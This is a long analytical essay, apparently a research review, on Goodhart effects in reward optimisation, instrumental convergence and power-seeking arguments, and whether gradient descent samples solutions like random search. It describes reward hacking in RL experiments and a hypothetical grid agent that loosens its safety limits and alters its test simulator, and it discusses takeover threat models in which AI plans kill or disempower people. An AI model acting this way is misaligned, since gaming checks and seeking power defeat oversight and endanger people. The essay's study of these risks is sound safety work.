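By Theorem 4, if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches 0. The formal statement leaves out independence, although Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the theorem requires it. The optimal policy multiplies each base probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, V therefore has the same distribution as it would if the score contained no error. For independent standard normal V and X, a β of 0.2 gives an average true value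 of 5 and a divergence of 25 nats, half of which comes from the error. The theorem also requires that an optimal policy exist, and none does for exponential errors with a mean of 1 when β is 1 or less.

Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and perhaps real value as well. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence. They trained a small language model with a target for the divergence and a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Halfway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text, though it used "the" more than usual. Later the reward passed a billion, and the text was almost entirely "the".

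### "Catastrophic" can mean no better than average

Kwa and colleagues use the term **catastrophic Goodhart** for cases where the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high while the true value is no better than the original model's. Selection has then added no value, but it hasn't necessarily done harm. If the original model gives harmless, mediocre answers, the selected answers are also mediocre on average.

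*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses "catastrophic" for something much worse. It compares an agent's performance with the value if nobody deploys an agent, and with the typically far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In its examples, an agent that performs catastrophically undoes benefits of past human activity.

Selecting options that score above a threshold can't lower the average true value if the error X is independent of the true value V. An option with a higher V is then always at least as likely to pass as one with a lower V, so the options that pass are at least as good on average as the original set. For selection to lower the average, large errors must be more common among bad options.

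### When the error depends on the true value

Normal errors are enough to cause harm if they are strongly and negatively correlated with true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for normal variables, the average of V above a high threshold t is approximately

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of X and c is their covariance. They assume that V varies more than X and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the tails are light. But suppose V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4 and the covariance is −1.5. The fraction is then −0.25, so the average true value falls as the threshold rises. The scores have the same distribution as with two independent standard normals, but options that score at least 10 are now worth −2.5 on average instead of 5.1.

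Selection can also do harm when a small group of options has unusually heavy-tailed errors. Suppose 99% of the options have independent standard normal values and errors, while the other 1% are worth −10 and have the Pareto error used above. The average true value before selection is −0.1.

| Threshold for U | Share of survivors worth −10 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.4 |
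| 6 | 78% | −7.1 |
| 10 | practically 100% | −10.0 |

Moderate selection works well here, and a test at a threshold of 3 would reveal very little of the danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version in which true value has no lower limit and worse options have heavier-tailed errors. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every true value, yet the average true value of the options that pass the threshold falls without limit as the threshold rises.

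A lighter-tailed error doesn't always help when the true value V and the error X are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where the true value can't fall below 0 and averages 1 before selection, and options with low true values tend to have larger errors. If the error's tail falls like 1/x², the options that pass a threshold of 10 have an average true value of about 0.01. With a thinner power-law tail, the average falls even faster, because a large error is then a stronger sign of a low true value.

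Kwa and colleagues also warn that even when errors are unbiased and light-tailed, stronger selection may not keep raising true value. In their example, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. They state that the average true value of the selected options approaches 0 under strong selection. It should approach 1, because among the options that can have errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. Their broader point still holds, because the average stops rising even though V has no upper limit.

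### Bounded scores and trade-offs

Limiting the score is one defence against heavy-tailed errors. If you clip the Pareto-error score at 3, every option that scored above 3 ties for first place. A maximiser that breaks ties at random then gets an average true value of 0.84, however many options it considers. Without clipping, that average would approach 0 as the number of options grew.

Clipping has a drawback when the true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if the reward left them out. It also matters whether the limit applies to individual rewards or to their average. If training capped only the benefit from a high *average* reward, a policy could get nearly all of that benefit from very rare, enormous errors. It would then gain more from reducing its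 divergence than from improving its ordinary answers.

The model U = V + X also leaves out competition between value and error. Suppose a writer has ten hours, and an hour spent on substance adds 1 to both the true value and the score, while an hour on appearance adds 2 to the score alone. Even without heavy tails, the highest score comes from spending all ten hours on appearance, which produces no true value.

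The trade-off can be dangerous when the score leaves out a safety margin. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An agent that acted at random would probably be too incompetent to do this. The paper also proves that a flawed reward can still improve on an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough, though the proof doesn't establish how weakly for any real system.

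### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses written by a language model. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the written responses. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret, and could have had either a light or a heavy tail.

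Random sampling reveals little about extremes rarer than about one in 30,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored only about 2.6 above the average for ordinary responses, and the original model would write it with a probability of around e^(−1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward while diverging from the original model by 13.35 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

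These results suggest that light tails are common, but they come from two fairly small models, and a stronger search might have found higher rewards. They also measure the whole reward U rather than the error alone. A light-tailed U makes a light-tailed error likely but does not prove it, because large positive errors could coincide with very low true values.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true reward first rises and then falls as selection for a learned reward gets stronger. The theorems predict no such over-optimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors do depend on true value, since responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

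### Over-optimisation in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the idea that the kind of error matters as well as its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true reward leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-N can't lower the true reward through that error. It also reports that a search over prompts raised the agreement between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the reference explanations' vocabulary. The model became no more precise at identifying defects, so the gain was useless but not harmful.

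Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the largest best-of-N measurement in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its pairwise comparisons of responses. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts.

In their mathematical model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the average gain is at most

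σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

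In the experiments, the highest true reward at any N grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the model predicts. That formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the main test, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same responses instead of training a policy. The true rewards weren't quite normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts they examined.

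Actual reinforcement learning shows clearer losses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of marking criteria and then tested them on different tasks. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps.

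*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in one training run for a search agent. The agent earned points for searching often, giving citations that looked well supported and using the right format. Its training reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The paper attributes the failure to the reward itself, since doubling the maximum response length didn't help.

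These runs ended below their best point, but the models may still have been better than before training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 new examples fell by 43 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only four. Its answers also became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. Independent errors can't explain a fall this large below the starting point.

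The damage began early, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when accuracy on a separate set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 33% as the proxy reward rose. The reported divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that figure covered whole responses, the model's underlying accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 percentage points between those steps. It is therefore probably an average per token, which can add up to far more over a long answer.

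Changing the training method doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that learn directly from human preferences without a separate reward model deteriorate in similar ways at high divergence. The survey also reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

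## Are most plans that achieve a very hard goal dangerous?

Selection can go wrong even when the score contains no error, because a plan can achieve exactly what somebody asked for and still do terrible damage. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that nearly all successful plans for a hard enough goal would do such damage.

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible plans in some formal language, weighted by length. You know only that carrying it out would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast **whole-brain emulation** (running a detailed simulation of a person's brain on a computer). He claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

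### Why a random plan might be lethal

Achieving a very hard goal usually requires acquiring a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. Bensinger adds that a plan is more likely to succeed if it also involves gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. People are both a resource and a threat, because our bodies, food, water and air are useful matter, and we might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan. *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the claim about removing threats by arguing that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt to build a competitor.

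This reasoning relies on **instrumental convergence**, the idea that similar means are useful for many different goals. The page *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, which we could recognise as the work of advanced aliens without knowing what it was for. People usually apply the idea to agents with goals, but Bensinger applies it to the plans themselves. He thinks the danger lies in the task, whatever sort of mind carries it out.

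Others have made similar claims. In a conversation retold in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, someone called John says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that makes the decisions. MIRI's *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) argues at greater length that useful tasks such as novel science are hard, and that creating AI systems able to do them will probably be catastrophic by default.

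A related argument is that hitting any target very precisely forces the world into an extreme state, far from its usual range, where people probably can't live. Human life depends on many quantities staying within narrow ranges, such as the oxygen in the air and the deadliness of viruses. Suppose there are 50 such quantities and each has to stay within a particular tenth of its possible range. If we drew each one at random, the probability that all 50 would be in range is 10⁻⁵⁰.

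Fixing one quantity doesn't randomise the others, so precision is dangerous mainly when the target depends on many other things that people need. With a good enough scale, you can make a dumpling that weighs one kilogram to the nearest milligram and leave the rest of the world much as it was. Holding atmospheric oxygen at exactly 21.456% would be more worrying, because that would mean controlling forests, fires and perhaps people.

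### What success does to the odds

Bensinger's random draw is a case of conditioning. The base distribution is the length-weighted set of plans, and the selection rule keeps any plan that succeeds. Call a plan lethal if carrying it out would kill everyone, and benign if it would do no serious harm. Then

Pr(lethal | success) / Pr(benign | success) = [Pr(lethal) / Pr(benign)] × [Pr(success | lethal) / Pr(success | benign)]

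The odds that a successful plan is lethal are the odds that any plan is lethal, multiplied by the ratio of lethal plans' success rate to that of other plans. Bensinger's reasons suggest that lethal plans succeed more often, but they don't show how rare lethal plans were to begin with. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Goal with ordinary routes | Goal without them |
|---|---|---|
| Odds beforehand, lethal to benign | 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 1 billion |
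| Lethal plans that succeed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Benign plans that succeed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Ratio of success rates | 10 | 1 trillion |
| Odds given success, lethal to benign | 1 to 100 million | 1,000 to 1 |

When ordinary routes to the goal are available, lethal plans succeed ten times as often as benign ones but make up only about one in 100 million successful plans. Showing that killing people helps a plan succeed is therefore not enough to show that most successful plans are lethal. For that to be true here, killing people would have to make a plan more than a billion times as likely to succeed. Without the ordinary routes, nearly all successful plans are lethal.

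Some of the replies to Bensinger question whether lethal plans would work. One commenter points out that if an AI system can't overpower humanity, none of its successful plans will involve doing so. Another compares a new AI system to a naked human dropped among wolves, where intelligence wouldn't help much. If people were harder to overpower, so that only a millionth as many plans would kill everyone, the odds in the right-hand column would change from 1,000 to 1 in favour of lethal plans to 1,000 to 1 against.

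Other commenters point out that new science needs experiments, and that people operate most of the equipment. Bensinger accepts that this could slow an AI system down, though he expects the system could learn a great deal from existing data. A plan that killed the laboratory staff too early would leave no one to run the experiments. But this protects people only until machines can do their work, and a plan could include waiting until then.

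The claim about removing threats has a different weakness. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. If so, plans that take over the world but spare people would succeed almost exactly as often as plans that kill them, and conditioning on success would hardly favour killing. The commenter concludes that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether people survive. A plan that takes over the world and spares people is still dangerous, but it isn't what Bensinger predicts.

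### Which plan is shorter?

The prior odds depend on what "weighted by length" means. Under the usual convention, each extra bit halves a plan's probability. If a lethal plan needs 1,000 particular bits and succeeds whatever the other bits are, all its versions together have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Lethal plans don't necessarily dominate, even though a plan that seizes enough power will work in countless variations. More variations don't make a plan more likely to be chosen if each is correspondingly less likely. A plan's likelihood depends on how many bits it has to get right. Suppose the lethal plan has to get 1,000 bits right. It is 1,024 times as likely as the best benign plan if the benign plan has to get 1,010 right, but 1,024 times less likely if the benign plan has to get only 990 right.

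A difference of 20 bits in plan length, less than three characters of ordinary computer text, is enough to reverse the answer. Nobody can estimate the length of a plan for whole-brain emulation that accurately. Taking over the world might need many extra steps, which would make lethal plans longer. But a benign plan might have to specify everything it must not damage, and Yudkowsky's essay about the Outcome Pump argues that human values take a lot of information to specify.

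Bensinger says that his conclusion holds for any existing formal language. But a language with a short word for "without hurting anyone" would make benign plans shorter, and one with a short word for "seize all available resources" would do the same for lethal plans. His claim holds only if lethal plans are shorter than benign ones by enough that the choice of language doesn't matter. He may be right that they are, but considering only plans that succeed doesn't show this.

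### Who draws plans at random?

Bensinger next claims that machine learning is on track to produce systems that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann, though he admits in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. This claim matters more than anything in the thought experiment. No AI developer intends to draw a plan at random, so without the claim the experiment would have little bearing on real AI systems.

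One commenter imagines a hunter-gatherer who hears about airlines and microprocessor factories and concludes that nobody could organise so much research and labour without enslaving huge numbers of people and killing anyone who got in the way. Yet people built these things gradually, while life mostly improved. Bensinger replies that this worked because humans have human values, and he thinks people could build whole-brain emulation safely in a wide variety of ways. This concedes a lot, because if people could find many benign plans for his own example, then the danger depends on who is doing the planning as well as on the task.

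Almost every random string of characters crashes when run as a computer program, but most programs people use run well because programmers don't pick strings at random. The defenders reply that new programs do crash, and that programmers fix them by watching them fail. Nobody could do that if the first failure of a powerful AI system killed everyone. The critics expect much weaker systems to fail first, in ways that people survive and learn from. This disagreement is about engineering and doesn't depend on the proportion of random programs that crash.

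In the comments under Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Quintin Pope objects more generally that any method of producing plans is random sampling from *some* distribution. A careful engineer, for example, samples from a distribution that puts most of its probability on careful designs. So we can't predict anything from calling an AI system a sampler until someone argues for a particular distribution, and Pope asks how that distribution differs from the one that human learning produces.

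One defender of the argument asks why it isn't enough that an AI system's tendencies differ from ours, since we then shouldn't expect it to choose the same kinds of plans. Pope answers that people's tendencies also differ from one another without making them all enemies, and that training on human writing gives AI systems somewhat human-like tendencies. Bensinger had already anticipated part of this, arguing that a system can learn to predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without resembling one.

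Another defender suggests restating the argument: human plans have unusual features that come from our biology and culture, neural networks lack these, and so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ. This defender also thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects things to go well.

This version is better because it is a claim about real AI systems that people could investigate. But it still doesn't show that the differences lead to lethal plans, since two planners can differ in many ways and both avoid killing people. Who should bear the burden of proof depends partly on how much risk to accept, and deciding that doesn't establish how likely lethal plans are.

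### Is the danger in the task?

*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026) challenges the idea that the danger is in the task. Alex Turner, who wrote his PhD on instrumental convergence, argues that the world determines which plans would work and what each would require, but not which plan an AI system chooses. That depends on what he calls "AI psychology", which covers anything that affects how the system chooses its next action. Weighting plans by length and discarding the failures is therefore an assumption about how AI systems choose. Turner doesn't claim that advanced AI will be safe.

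Turner uses the term **alignment tax** for the chance of success that a planner gives up by considering only safe plans. If a task is harmful in itself, such as torturing everyone forever, no safe plan exists and the danger comes from the task. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from the planner. For tasks between these extremes, the size of the tax depends on the world, and whether the AI system accepts the lower chance of success to stay safe depends on the system.

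According to Turner, people who say the danger comes from the task implicitly assume that the planner chooses the plan most likely to succeed. Suppose the best lethal plan has a 99% chance of success and the best benign plan has a 98% chance. A maximiser always chooses the lethal plan. But if the two plans were equally likely to begin with, conditioning on success gives the lethal plan only 50.3% of the time.

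Bensinger's thought experiment describes conditioning, but in the comments he argues that powerful enough optimisation behaves like maximisation for practical purposes. This changes the argument, because a maximiser can choose a lethal plan for a tiny advantage, even if lethal plans are extremely rare. Bensinger would then have to show that real AI systems come close to maximising, rather than that most successful plans are lethal.

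A commenter on Turner's post thinks facts about most plans can still be informative. For example, if you close a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, you will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because so few arrangements of the particles are like that. With just 10,000 particles, the chance is about one in 10²³. In principle you could sort the particles by tracking them and moving the door very rapidly, but this hardly undermines the explanation. The commenter doesn't know whether AI is like this, and says Turner's argument doesn't settle the question.

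The comparison works for the gas because an ordinary person closing a door isn't selecting for where the particles are. A planner that finds one of the extremely rare plans that achieve whole-brain emulation is already doing something like sorting the particles, so we can't assume that its plans are typical in every other respect. If its training also selected effectively for avoiding harm, its plans could be atypically safe. The comparison is much more worrying if training selected only for success. We can't learn what neural-network training actually samples from by counting plans.

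Turner thinks someone could reasonably defend the weaker claim that optimising hard for success will by default produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many plans are unsafe. This claim keeps most of Bensinger's worry but makes its assumption about the planner explicit.

### Counting goals instead of plans

Turner also thinks Bensinger is wrong to call his claim instrumental convergence. That term means that most *goals* encourage similar behaviour, such as seeking power. Bensinger claims that most *plans* for one hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls **success-conditioned convergence**. The theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, is about goals.

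Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player's character eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can end up with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose an agent values one outcome at 10, another at 5 and the last at 0. There are six ways to assign those values:

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
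|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

An agent that picks the best outcome stays alive in four of the six cases. Staying alive can lead to either of two outcomes and dying leads to only one, so survival is best in twice as many cases. Turner and Tadepalli count this as seeking power, because an agent that survives can still choose between outcomes.

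Their theorem generalises the count. A decision rule has a parameter, such as the values in the table, and the parameter's **orbit** is the set of all its rearrangements. The rule is **retargetable** from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed rearrangement turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. Because the same rearrangement always turns different settings into different results, every orbit contains at least as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

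If n rearrangements each do this and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many settings favour B. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because you can swap the ghost's value with either the apple's or the cherry's. Each of the two settings that favour the ghost therefore gives two new settings that favour survival.

This proof doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also avoids the ghost in four of the six cases. An agent that picks at random survives two-thirds of the time whatever the values are. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. All of these rules are retargetable, unlike a rule that always chooses the ghost, because changing that rule's parameter makes no difference.

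The theorem counts settings but doesn't give the probability that anyone will choose them. With the rule that takes a number, five out of six settings lead to survival, but a designer who always enters 1 gets the ghost every time. Developers don't choose an AI system's goals by shuffling values among outcomes. To turn the count into a probability, you would have to show that training makes the settings in each orbit about equally likely, or at least doesn't favour the safe ones.

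The count also depends on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose four ghosts could catch the character, and you count each death as a separate outcome. There are now four ways to die and two ways to survive, so dying is best under two-thirds of the rearrangements, even though the game itself hasn't changed.

Avoiding a ghost is also much less extreme than taking power from humanity. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more capable learning algorithms will be more retargetable and may eventually produce agents that do take power, but they say this is speculation. The theorem gives a reason to expect flexible agents to keep their options open under many goals, but it doesn't show how far they would go to do so.

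### From useful to catastrophic

Philosophers have concentrated on that last step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Only the strongest claim supports the usual argument for existential catastrophe.

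David Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still not want to take it from everyone.

A common response is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning their goals will differ from what people want. Thorstad replies that misalignment in this sense covers differences of every size. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. The strongest claim requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs the harm.

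He illustrates this with a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system looking for a cure for cancer gives everyone tumours to test drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would act during a long task under pressure to succeed, since an agent can know that something is wrong and still do it.

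Thorstad's broader criticism doesn't depend on the chatbot. Known failures involve much smaller harms, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, and many of them come from very simple systems. More capable systems could fail in worse ways, but the theorem and the random-plan argument don't show how likely that is. His earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges for theorems of this kind and applies them to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues.

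Other philosophers have examined which means are convergent. In a draft paper, Gallow uses decision theory and finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices even when its basic desires are random. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents needn't try to preserve their goals, because abandoning a goal isn't itself a failure to take the means to it. If this is right, goal preservation should be removed from the usual list of convergent means, but an agent could still want resources for whatever goals it has at the time.

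### Hard goals and ordinary routes

Difficulty makes lethal plans more likely only if it rules out benign plans in particular. If a goal becomes 100 billion times harder to achieve by lethal and benign plans alike, the odds between them stay the same. The right-hand column of the first table is frightening because only benign success has become 100 billion times rarer.

Starting from human plans helps much less when the goal is very hard. As with a quantilizer, the rarer the plans that survive selection, the more selection can raise the chance of a catastrophe. If only one human plan in a trillion would succeed, almost all the successful plans could be catastrophic even if only one human plan in a billion is. Bensinger is right that the safety of familiar human plans is weak evidence about plans for goals far beyond what people can do.

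But people usually achieve hard goals by dividing them into easier ones. Suppose a project consists of 20 research tasks, each with ordinary routes as good as those in the left-hand column. The chance that any of the 20 chosen plans is lethal is then about one in 5 million. This wouldn't hold if steps that were harmless alone were lethal together, or if one step had no ordinary route. The estimate also assumes that an AI system would plan new research as safely as it planned familiar tasks. Bensinger doubts this, because novel science would be unlike almost everything in the system's training.

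How dangerous the plans are may depend as much on the deadline as on how ambitious the goal is. If people could build whole-brain emulation safely, as Bensinger believes, ordinary routes to it exist, but they might take decades. A one-month deadline would rule out most of them, much as a five-second deadline rules out a rescue by firefighters.

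## Do search methods find the most numerous solutions or the easiest to reach?

The random-plan argument assumes that a search picks at random from all the solutions that would work. Real searches start from a particular point, make small changes and usually stop at the first result that is good enough. If there are n solutions of some kind and the search returns each of them with an average probability of r, it returns that kind with probability n × r. Counting solutions gives only n. A thousand solutions that each turn up once in a million runs have a combined probability of 0.1%, while ten that each turn up once in 50 runs have a combined probability of 20%.

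### Evolution and the shapes of RNA

In biology, a **genotype** is a genetic sequence and a **phenotype** is the physical trait it produces. Mutation changes genotypes but selection acts on phenotypes, and many genotypes usually produce the same phenotype. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied the consequences using RNA, a molecule built from four chemical letters that folds into a shape. The roughly 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters form only 11,219 shapes in a standard folding model, and a small fraction of those shapes accounts for most of the sequences.

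The first experiment asked how long mutation takes to produce each new shape. Schaper and Louis simulated 100 molecules that shared one common shape and waited for others to appear. In the simplest case, the median wait is

T = log 2 / (N · L · μ · φ)

where N is the population size, L the number of letters, μ the mutation rate per letter and φ the chance that a mutation turns the current shape into the new one. The simulated waits were longer than this, because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours, but they were still proportional to 1/φ. The commonest shapes took about 1,000 generations to appear. After 2 billion generations, over 42% of the shapes that were a single mutation away still hadn't appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10 trillion.

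The chance φ of reaching a new shape is roughly proportional to the number of sequences that fold into it, so numerous shapes are usually also easy to reach. But 2,580 shapes had a φ of zero from this starting point, including some very common ones. Schaper and Louis report that only four of these typically appeared, on a timescale where double mutations start to matter. When a shape had many sequences but was hard to reach, the difficulty of reaching it had more effect on the result than the number of sequences.

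A second experiment added selection. A population of 1,000 molecules could evolve into either of two fitter shapes, and mutations produced one of them about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was 0.2% fitter than the starting shape. It was much more likely to take over the population even when the rare shape was much fitter, whereas a maximiser would always choose the fitter shape. By the usual formula for a new mutation's chance of spreading, the rare shape would need to be about 10% fitter than the starting shape to have an equal chance of taking over first.

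Higher mutation rates gave the rare shape more chances to appear. At low rates, the common shape often arose several times in quick succession, which helped it further. According to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), other biologists had described a similar effect in 2008 as the "ascent of the abundant".

Evidence from real organisms supports the same conclusion. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* finds that drawing random sequences predicts well how often each RNA shape occurs in nature, even though the draw ignores natural selection. Selection could still matter by favouring some sequences over others with the same shape. But to favour a rare shape over a common one, it would have to overcome a very large difference in frequency. The most common shape is about 10 orders of magnitude more frequent than the rarest for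 sequences of 20 letters, and an estimated 50 or more for sequences of 100 letters. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* also finds unequal frequencies in models of proteins and self-assembling tiles.

### Is gradient descent a random sampler?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it fits a set of examples. **Gradient descent** does this by repeatedly changing them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large network can fit the same examples in an enormous number of ways, and many of them give bad answers on new examples, yet trained networks usually do well. One explanation is that gradient descent favours good solutions. Another, the **volume hypothesis**, is that good solutions fill most of the parameter space that fits the examples, so almost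 any method would find one.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared gradient descent with conditioning. They trained a network a million times on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images. They then estimated how often each labelling would occur if they instead drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted all 10,000 training images.

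There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 new images, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and random sampling. Gradient descent got 1.88% of the images wrong on average, and random sampling got 1.61% wrong. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's structure, rather than gradient descent, is the main reason networks generalise well.

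Drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images would be infeasible, so the probabilities for random sampling come from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The agreement has also been shown only for common labellings. A million runs of gradient descent are too few to measure how often it finds a labelling with a one-in-a-billion chance, and Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that the match extends to labellings with many errors. Even for common labellings, the two probabilities typically agree only to within a factor of ten, which is close on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude but would be a large error in an estimate of how often a system fails.

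Some experiments did draw random networks until one fitted, but they used far fewer images and their results conflicted. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group found the random networks about as good as trained ones, while a second found them worse and pointed to confounding factors in the first group's method.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. They used small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and is more likely to reject a move to a combination it has already visited often. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the strength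 of this bias against each one shows how many networks have it.

The table gives the basic network's accuracy at sorting new images into ten categories. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothes. The random networks all fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
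|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 training images, gradient descent finds networks that perform far better than a typical network that fits the same images. With 600, the gap is less than half as large. There are exceptions, such as a deeper network on MNIST, for which the gap grew from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues say they aren't trying to model large-scale training directly, so it would be rash to extend the trend to a modern language model.

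How well random guessing works also depends on the network's shape. Alexander and colleagues study matrix factorisation, a simplified neural network that multiplies several matrices to reconstruct an unknown one from partial measurements. They prove that as the matrices get wider, guessing until something fits becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. But as the number of matrices grows, guessing recovers the unknown matrix perfectly, at least in the simplest version of the model. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

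The newest result favours random sampling. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) draw the parameters of a standard type of network, with width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network with width w and depth d could explain the data, the chance of a wrong answer on a new example is at most wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. The large network can imitate the small one in exponentially many ways, because most of its spare parameters can vary with little effect on the output. With enough data, these copies of a good solution vastly outnumber the bad solutions.

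A very large network needs correspondingly more examples for this guarantee to be useful. The guarantee also limits only the average error on examples like those in training, and that average could be tiny even if the network did something terrible once in a million cases.
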